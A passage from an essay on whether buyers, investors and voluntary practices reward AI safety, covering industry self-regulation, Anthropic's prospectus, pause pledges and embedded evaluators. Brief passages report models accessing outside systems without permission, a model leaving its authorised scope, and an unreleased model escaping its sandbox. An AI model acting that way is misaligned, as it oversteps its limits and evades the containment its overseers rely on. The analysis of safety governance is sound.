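Companies may also exceed the legal minimum to stop legislators from raising it. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, praised how Responsible Care had developed but acknowledged the argument that it began as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses when the public benefits from companies cutting pollution voluntarily to avoid a law. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut. People harmed by the remaining pollution then decide whether to spend money campaigning for a law. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough pollution that campaigning isn't worth the money.

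Suppose a law would prevent $100 million of harm to a plant's neighbours and cost the industry $60 million. The neighbours would have to spend $30 million campaigning for it, so they would gain $70 million overall. If the industry instead voluntarily prevents $72 million of harm at a cost of $35 million, the neighbours are $2 million better off than with the law and have no reason to campaign. The industry saves $25 million, and both sides can gain because nobody pays for a campaign.

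This result depends on the neighbours knowing how much harm the programme prevents. If they believe the industry's claim of $72 million but the programme prevents only $10 million of harm, they give up a law that would have left them $60 million better off. They can also lose if legislators would have acted without a campaign. In that case they would have received the full $100 million without paying for a campaign, so the voluntary programme leaves them $28 million worse off. There is a similar danger in the model by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, where a leading firm's early commitment can persuade the government to set a weaker standard.

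| | Harm prevented | Neighbours' campaign cost | Neighbours' gain | Industry's cost | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law after a campaign | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Law without a campaign | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Honest voluntary programme | $72 million | $0 | $72 million | $35 million | $37 million |
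| Mostly empty programme | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |

Maxwell and his co-authors found some evidence that the threat of a law changes behaviour. American states with more members of conservation groups, where companies had more reason to expect strict laws, had larger cuts in toxic releases. Those states may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly officials enforced existing rules. In the same period, the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, one study found that it led to significant cuts, but a later study argued that the effect vanished after accounting for changes over time.

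Responsible Care may have done more to improve the industry's image than to cut its emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the programme began. Trust in the programme's members may have been partly justified, since they seem to have had fewer accidents. But if people also took membership as a sign of lower pollution, they were mistaken, and the mistake would have weakened the case for a stricter law.

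### What separated the programmes that worked

| Programme | Who checked members | What a poor performer faced | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The members themselves | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Pollution fell no faster than at other companies, but there were probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | An audit of its management system | No measurable further change in emissions or accidents |
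| ISO 14001 certification | Outside auditors | Yearly audits, but no clear penalty for poor results | Mixed, with some studies finding fewer violations and lower emissions |
| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Higher premiums, embarrassment before other chief executives and possible action by the NRC | Far fewer shutdowns, partly for other reasons |

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed what effective programmes have in common. They rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they judge compliance clearly and impartially, and they often use third parties to check it. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that the third parties matter less than the discipline. Inspectors who understand the work can identify a careless company, but the company will not change unless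 a bad report has consequences for it.

The White House accord promises an external auditor for AI developers but sets no penalty for a bad audit, so it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Frontier developers could inspect one another, although they compete far more fiercely than nuclear companies did. But the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't let any authority recall a model, as the European Commission can, so an AI version of INPO in those states could not ask a regulator to recall a model if its developer ignored inspectors.

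## Whether buyers of AI reward safer developers

Unlike the nuclear institute, which barely needed customers, a market for safer AI depends on them. Businesses now spend enough on AI for sales figures to give some idea of whether those buyers reward safety.

A sale can reward three different things, and the developer's revenue doesn't show which. A bank might choose a model because it writes better code (capability), because it rarely invents facts or leaks account details (reliability for the buyer, or buyer-facing safety), or because it refuses to help someone break into a stranger's network (third-party safety).

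### Why businesses chose Claude

Most of the favourable evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, interviewed Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce. Johnston said customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

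This is a case of buyers asking for a safer product, but the account comes from one executive at a partner company, who did not say how many customers asked or what they would have paid. A hospital also has its own reasons to want security, because it would have to answer for a leak of patient records. The example therefore concerns safety that protects the buyer.

Other customers in the same article gave different reasons. The design company Figma liked Claude's code, and Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did such tasks better than its rivals.

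Market share does not show which of these reasons led buyers to choose a developer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published survey figures giving Anthropic about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed to its million business customers, while Anthropic claimed just over 300,000. Data that both companies gave investors in summer 2025 narrowly support Menlo's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI, showing revenue of $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI from selling access to their models for use in other companies' products.

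Prices are more informative than market share because a buyer who pays extra gives something up. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the developer platform Vercel reported that open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

If those figures cover the same period, Vercel's customers pay on average at least 1.9 times as much per unit of text for Claude as for other developers' models. If customers spent $100 on 100 units, Anthropic would receive about $66 for fewer than 50 units, and the other developers would receive about $34 for more than 50.

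That is a large difference, but open models were also about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. A customer with a hard programming job might pay double for Claude without thinking about safety.

Anthropic has also had to respond to its rivals' prices. It cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In Kranton's model, this kind of competition can eliminate a reputation premium.

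Buyers were already worried about cost. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, conducted by the consultancy Bain and cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%. Companies disappointed by their savings from AI are unlikely to voluntarily pay more for safeguards that protect other people.

### The Pentagon dispute

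In early 2026 Anthropic refused the American military's request to use Claude for any lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human involvement. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei a deadline to loosen the restrictions. If he missed it, the Pentagon might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would require companies that do business with the Pentagon to certify that they don't use Claude.

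The dispute was about what a customer may do with the model, so it provides little evidence about whether buyers value a model that fails less often. It resembles the intimate-image case, because the restriction protected people outside the sale and made the product less useful to this customer. The Pentagon did not doubt Claude's quality, and a defence official told Axios, "The problem for these guys is they are that good." Anthropic could risk refusing partly because Claude was hard to replace, an advantage that a developer with a mediocre model would not have had.

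The Pentagon could also punish a supplier in ways that ordinary customers cannot. President Trump said in February that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon applied the label. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned investors that, regardless of how the courts ruled, the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

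Many people seemed to take Anthropic's side, and Claude's app climbed the App Store rankings after the refusal. But the app is free to download, and weeks of news coverage would have introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it. The downloads may still have benefited Anthropic. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that people who try Claude themselves "become advocates within their organizations".

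Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, so losing federal business did not cripple it. But it was also releasing popular new products then, and nobody has worked out how much of the growth, if any, came from people who admired the refusal.

### Sales after accidents and scandals

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and the leaked user images and the Medicare intrusion in September. If buyers punish carelessness quickly, OpenAI should have lost ground to Anthropic that quarter.

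In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's accounts and found that the company had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI. He attributed this mainly to the products. Users disliked several of Anthropic's new models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention. Astra also led Fable in spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, with about 13% of businesses' AI spending to Fable's roughly 8%, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment website.

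OpenAI may still have lost some customers over the incidents, but a popular new model could have brought in more customers than OpenAI lost. Large customers also take time to change suppliers, so some may leave later. Anthropic, the obvious alternative, had a similar problem. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models accessed outside companies' systems without permission during tests. Anthropic blamed a testing environment that allowed internet access by mistake. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the incidents would have struggled to find an equally good model from a developer with a clean record.

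The Grok scandal is a clearer example of harm to outsiders. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. In the same month, xAI announced $20 billion of new investment and Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. The scandal may have put off some advertisers, parents or companies, but it did not deter those investors or the Pentagon, a very large customer. The pressure that led xAI to change Grok came largely from governments.

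Anthropic itself later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing services from SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now known. Because Anthropic was buying computing power rather than a chatbot, Grok's faults would not affect Claude's answers. But the purchase shows that even a company that markets itself on safety will buy from a supplier whose product harmed other people if the company badly needs what the supplier has.

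### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, is useful evidence because a company can face legal claims if it misleads them.

The prospectus presents safety as something that protects the business. If Anthropic fails to manage AI's risks, its brand and financial results could suffer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The prospectus is more specific about the drawbacks of safety measures, which "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accept fewer constraints. More than 80% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so it has a lot to lose from a late release.

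Stricter enforcement of its usage policies and commercial terms would reduce Anthropic's revenue, because it keeps earning from customers while it investigates them. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules. Only part of that sum is a cost of safety, because some of these customers broke commercial terms and may have endangered nobody.

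The prospectus's emphasis on costs does not prove that safety loses money. Lawyers write risk warnings to cover whatever might go wrong, and they have less reason to estimate the goodwill a company has earned. Mowshowitz thought the document played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make Anthropic sound more like a normal company.

Amodei has described safety as both a help and a burden to Anthropic's business. He told Kahn in 2025 that there were "synergies" between safety research and building models that businesses want. A few months later he said on a podcast that commercial pressure was intense and that Anthropic made it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). Both statements can be true if customers pay for some of the safety work and not the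 rest. When a critic challenged Anthropic's record in October 2026, Amodei listed sacrifices it had made, including very strict filtering of biology, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Most of these measures protect people other than the customer, and Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the sacrifices had been costly.

Anthropic can also fund some safety work that never earns back its cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An expensive precaution at Anthropic may therefore reflect only what its founders want, so it does not prove that the market rewards such precautions.

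### The share price after the November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

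It is tempting to read this as a reward for caution, but $190 billion was more than five times Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September. It is hard to believe that investors valued a six-week delay so highly, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three other reasons they may have had to buy:

- There were reports that Anthropic was about to publish something about the security of encryption.
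- Traders speculated that its November revenue had beaten expectations.
- MSCI was adding the shares to its global stock indices at the close of trading, and funds that copy an index have to buy what is in it.

The timing also suggests that something besides the delay contributed to the gain. Just before 11 a.m. in New York, well after news of the delay was out, the shares were up 7.83%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026). About half of the day's gain came later.

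The share price was already volatile before anyone announced a delay. Anthropic sold the shares at $83. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed two days later at $91.88, 24% above that low. Less than two weeks of such trading is too little for a reliable event study.

Even if investors welcomed the delay, they may have been thinking of their own interests, since the delay was partly meant to make the model, the company's most valuable property, harder to steal. Some of the news may also have been old, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to training a new model, for the same reason. At most, the share price shows that a delay for safety need not frighten investors. That is of some use to a board worried about the market's reaction, but it doesn't show that the delay made money.

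Earlier signs of weaker safety had not deterred investors either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, points out that Anthropic's safety grade from an outside evaluator fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and that the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and investors put in $30 billion the same month. Revenue was growing so fast that investors could have disliked both changes and still paid more for the shares, but any penalty was too small to notice.

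### How people react to safety advertising

Anthropic tried to turn concern about AI into trust in the company with a television advertisement that showed a burning house and tombstones. Gioino thinks the advertisement backfired with the general public, but accepts that engineers, business customers and investors may take talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence.

She cites polls showing that the public is wary of AI. Gallup found that nearly half of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei denied that warnings by company heads were to blame for this wariness and wrote that the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it had promised.

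The polls can't settle that disagreement, because they covered AI in general and did not compare people who had seen the advertisement with people who had not. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, yet their use of it kept climbing. That is a bigger problem for the market argument, because distrust puts little pressure on a developer if people keep using its product.

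Advertising safety also gives critics a standard to hold a company to. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and a group of prominent scientists and technologists published a statement attacking its safety branding. The statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The share sale still raised about $81 billion, the most on record. A company that promises less is a less obvious target for such criticism, which may make some developers reluctant to advertise safety.

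### A study that could isolate a safety premium

To measure what buyers will pay for safety, researchers need to vary safety while holding capability and reliability constant. Those conditions rarely occur in the market, though the leading models had become easier to compare by late November 2026. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's newest Astra model matched Anthropic's newest Fable on one index of capability and was three points behind on another. But the two still differed in price, style and brand.

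A choice experiment can separate these features. Researchers could recruit 500 people who approve AI purchases at banks, hospitals and software companies, and show each of them 12 pairs of unnamed models. For every model, a computer would pick one version of each feature at random:

| Feature | One version | The other version | Who mainly benefits from the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Completes 80% of a set of office tasks | Completes 85% | The buyer |
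| Reliability | Leaks confidential data in 4 of 1,000 tests | Leaks it in 1 of 1,000 | The buyer |
| Third-party safety | Blocks 90% of attempts to attack a stranger's systems | Blocks 99% | People outside the sale |
| Monthly price per employee | $30 | $33 | The buyer, if the price is lower |

Because the computer picks each version separately, models with better safeguards against attacks would be no more capable than the others on average. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature adds to a model's value in the buyer's eyes:

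value = a × capability + b × reliability + c × third-party safety − d × price

The amount buyers will pay for the stronger safeguards is c/d, where c is how much the safeguards raise a model's chance of being chosen and d is how much each extra dollar a month lowers it. If the safeguards raise that chance by 3 percentage points and each extra dollar lowers it by 6, buyers will pay $0.50 a month for them.

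That amount has to cover both the cost of the safeguards and the reputation premium. If the safeguards cost $0.40 and buyers need three periods to discover cheating, the earlier formula gives a patient developer a minimum premium of about $0.13. The developer would have to charge $0.53, so it could not sell the safeguards honestly for $0.50, even though buyers valued them at more than they cost.

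The same experiment could measure how much less buyers care about harm to strangers than about harm to customers like themselves. Half of the participants would read that one developer's agent had leaked its customers' files, and the other half would read that the agent had done equal damage to a company that had never been a customer. Some buyers in the second group might avoid the developer only because they feared a lawsuit or thought their own network would be next. Researchers could tell some participants, chosen at random, that the developer would pay all legal costs and that the fault could not affect customers' systems. Any remaining reluctance would be closer to a real preference for protecting other people.

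People say in surveys that they would pay more for safety than they do when spending their company's money, as Ford may have found with seat belts, so the researchers would also need to observe real purchases. A platform that sells many developers' models could randomly divide its business customers into three groups. All three would see each model's price and capability. The second group would also see an independent reliability grade, and the third would see both that grade and a third-party safety grade. Comparing the third group's spending with the second's over the following year would show whether the safety grade shifted any spending.

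The groups would have to be large. With 2,000 companies in each, and about half choosing the safer developer as their main supplier, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 3 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would require roughly 20,000 companies per group, and reliably detecting a 1-point shift would require even more.

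## Whether AI developers have gone beyond the law and stayed there

Nobody has yet measured what AI buyers would pay for third-party safety, but developers' conduct since 2023 provides another test of the market argument. A voluntary practice supports that argument only if it went beyond the law when a developer adopted it, rivals then matched it, and it lasted once it became expensive.

### Safety frameworks

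Anthropic published the first safety framework from a frontier developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no law required one. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025.

Meta's timing probably had little to do with customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs, or a draft, within days. By then, Anthropic's example had been available to all four for more than a year.

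Publishing a safety framework costs little, and developers have kept doing it. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, so publishing no longer exceeds the legal minimum there, although the commitments in a framework still can.

However, a developer can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". If California can enforce only the compliance framework, the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy depend mainly on Anthropic's reputation.

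### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous. That December, OpenAI similarly promised to stop developing a model if its risk stayed above a set level even with safeguards. Both promises went well beyond the law and could become very expensive if a rival was close behind.

OpenAI qualified its position first, saying in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would adjust its safeguards only if it judged that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

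Anthropic dropped its safety pledge in February 2026. The company said it would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. It explained that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". A spokeswoman said the company had always expected to revise its policy quickly.

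The pledge therefore failed the third test. Anthropic's revised policy still allows for a pause when the company has a long lead and would lose little by pausing, but Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in a close race, when it would lose the most.

Conditional promises also let one careless company affect the others. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Clauses like OpenAI's would then let the others consider weakening their own safeguards, which unconditional promises would not allow. OpenAI's conditions would still limit how far the company could go.

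The case for dropping the pledge comes partly from the idea of a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On that reasoning, a company that pauses alone gives up some of its influence over less careful rivals. The same reasoning could excuse almost any decision not to pause, so an outsider would want evidence that the influence has had some effect.

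### Models held back in 2026

Developers have still restricted access to models without a firm promise to do so. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first.

OpenAI went further and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report relaying the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter summary of the press coverage.

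These decisions protected different people. An agent that exceeds its authority can damage its own customer's files, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason not to sell one. Restricting a model that is good at hacking mostly protects the owners of vulnerable software, many of whom are not the developer's customers.

A restricted release also costs less than a cancelled one, because the developer can still charge the customers it selects and needs fewer chips to serve them. Restricting one model did not necessarily slow a company down, either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

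Anthropic's record that month was mixed. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but three weeks later Amodei said it had postponed the general release of some other advanced models that had not met its standards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic wanted to get better at spotting misuse before releasing them. That precaution mainly benefits third parties.

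### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. No law required either company to do this.

Outside testers had usually examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to worrying behaviour. A tester who sees only the model learns little about either.

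Anthropic delivered first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

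Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI announced its programme with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The four organisations can use some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that Apollo would send six people for four months and could publicly explain the limits on its work.

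The four organisations assessing OpenAI can see less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

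In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Anthropic had only partly kept its own promise. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but delivered a narrower version of the practice about two months later.

It is too early to say whether either programme will last. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The programmes will become expensive for them when an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a product or help someone sue.

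### The steps of 30 November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced two further steps and said such measures demonstrate Anthropic's belief in the laws it wants. The company moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his two reasons: to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

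Anthropic continued its smaller research projects while it delayed pretraining its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

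According to Freedom Bunker, he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

The other step is a trial rule for any new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training ends, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make its successors more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.

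He also asked for a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The 14-day rule is an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen it. But the race models predict this difference, since caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when the law also binds its competitors.

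A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

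OpenAI has published its own commercially sensitive perplexity figures, but outsiders cannot verify them. It has also proposed, in an essay, limits on how far AI can surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay did not specify who would check that developers respected the limits, or what would happen to one that did not. Because the limits are a proposal for the whole industry, they do not yet count as safety beyond the legal minimum at OpenAI.

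Altman and Brockman also noted that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, which they said put it at a competitive disadvantage. They added that a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are applying comparable standards. That uncertainty helps explain why voluntary caution is hard to sustain.

| Practice | Beyond the law at the time? | Did rivals match it? | Did it last when costly? |
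|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, until California required it in 2026 | Yes, after between 3 and 17 months | Yes, but it was never very costly |
| Promising to pause | Yes | OpenAI made a similar promise | No, OpenAI qualified its promise in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its own in 2026 |
| Restricting or cancelling a release | Yes, in the United States | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did so in 2026 | Unclear, as most restrictions were recent or partial |
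| Embedding outside evaluators | Yes | OpenAI did, with narrower access | Too early to tell |
| Delaying training for safety | Yes | OpenAI paused in September, before Anthropic's delay | Too early to tell for Anthropic |

The least burdensome practice in the table spread furthest and lasted longest. The promise to pause would have been the most burdensome in a close race, and neither company kept it in its original form.

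### How far apart the developers are

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The experts rely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the institute averages their grades.

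| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved closer to Anthropic over the year, as would be expected if Anthropic's lead was pushing its nearest rivals to improve. Meta and xAI also improved but remained far behind, which is the weakness Adler identified in the race to the top.

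The change in these grades over a year is weak evidence, though. The institute changed its indicators and some of its experts between editions. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more documents or answering the questionnaire, much as a nursing home could raise its star rating through its own reports. The December 2025 grades also came before Anthropic dropped its pledge, the Hugging Face break-in occurred, or any evaluator moved into a developer's offices.

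Even the leaders scored badly on the most serious harms. No company earned better than a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than people. The C+ that Anthropic and OpenAI shared puts them ahead of the other three developers, but it does not show that either company is safe enough.

### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's training delay would support the market argument if it was meant to win customers, but there is little direct evidence that it was. Customers cannot yet use the model, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay about legislation. Better alignment could eventually make the model more reliable for customers, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so delaying a new one also costs it money.

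Security is a more convincing motive. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic would lose its most valuable property, and the thief could run the model without its safeguards. The company would want to prevent this even if no customer heard about it. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any safety or security incident, but earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI could have made him more cautious.

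The prospect of new law may also have influenced Anthropic. It was already seeking a federal law, and a company that has made a sacrifice has a stronger case for requiring its rivals to do the same. Anthropic would also find a new rule easier to meet if it had already moved staff and computing clusters. Liability gives it another reason to be careful, since California had sued OpenAI for losing control of AI agents only two weeks earlier.

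Staff pressure is harder to judge from outside. Amodei says thousands of candidates have come to Anthropic, many because of some responsible practice, so employees who care about safety might leave if the company became careless. Moving more than 100 technical people to safety work could help keep such employees. But Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the same month that a senior safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, announced his departure, so fear of losing such people does not always decide what the company does.

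The explanation that best fits the record is that Amodei acted on his own beliefs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had written in September that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities, and explained why he had changed his mind about the pace. The delay was consistent with that argument. But even a sincere belief is convenient for someone who hopes to influence a law, so his essays alone cannot settle the question.

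Internal records could show why Anthropic delayed. If its engineers reported in October that the clusters were not secure enough, security would be the likely cause. If its sales staff had been telling managers that banks wanted a delay, buyers would explain more of the decision. Records of how Anthropic used the chips it had reserved for training would also help show what the delay cost, which would be less if those chips spent six weeks serving paying customers.

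Some public evidence will come in January. If a rival releases a better model before Anthropic finishes its security work and Anthropic still extends the delay, belief and security become better explanations. If Anthropic instead starts training at once, competitive pressure was stronger than the motives Amodei described.

### Why OpenAI let evaluators in

At first, the case for a race to the top looks stronger here. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge the same day. A developer with a damaged reputation may find it especially hard to refuse what its closest rival has just offered.

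But by then OpenAI faced several pressures. It had paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about pausing jointly with rival developers. Altman was therefore considering dramatic safety measures before Amodei made his pledge.

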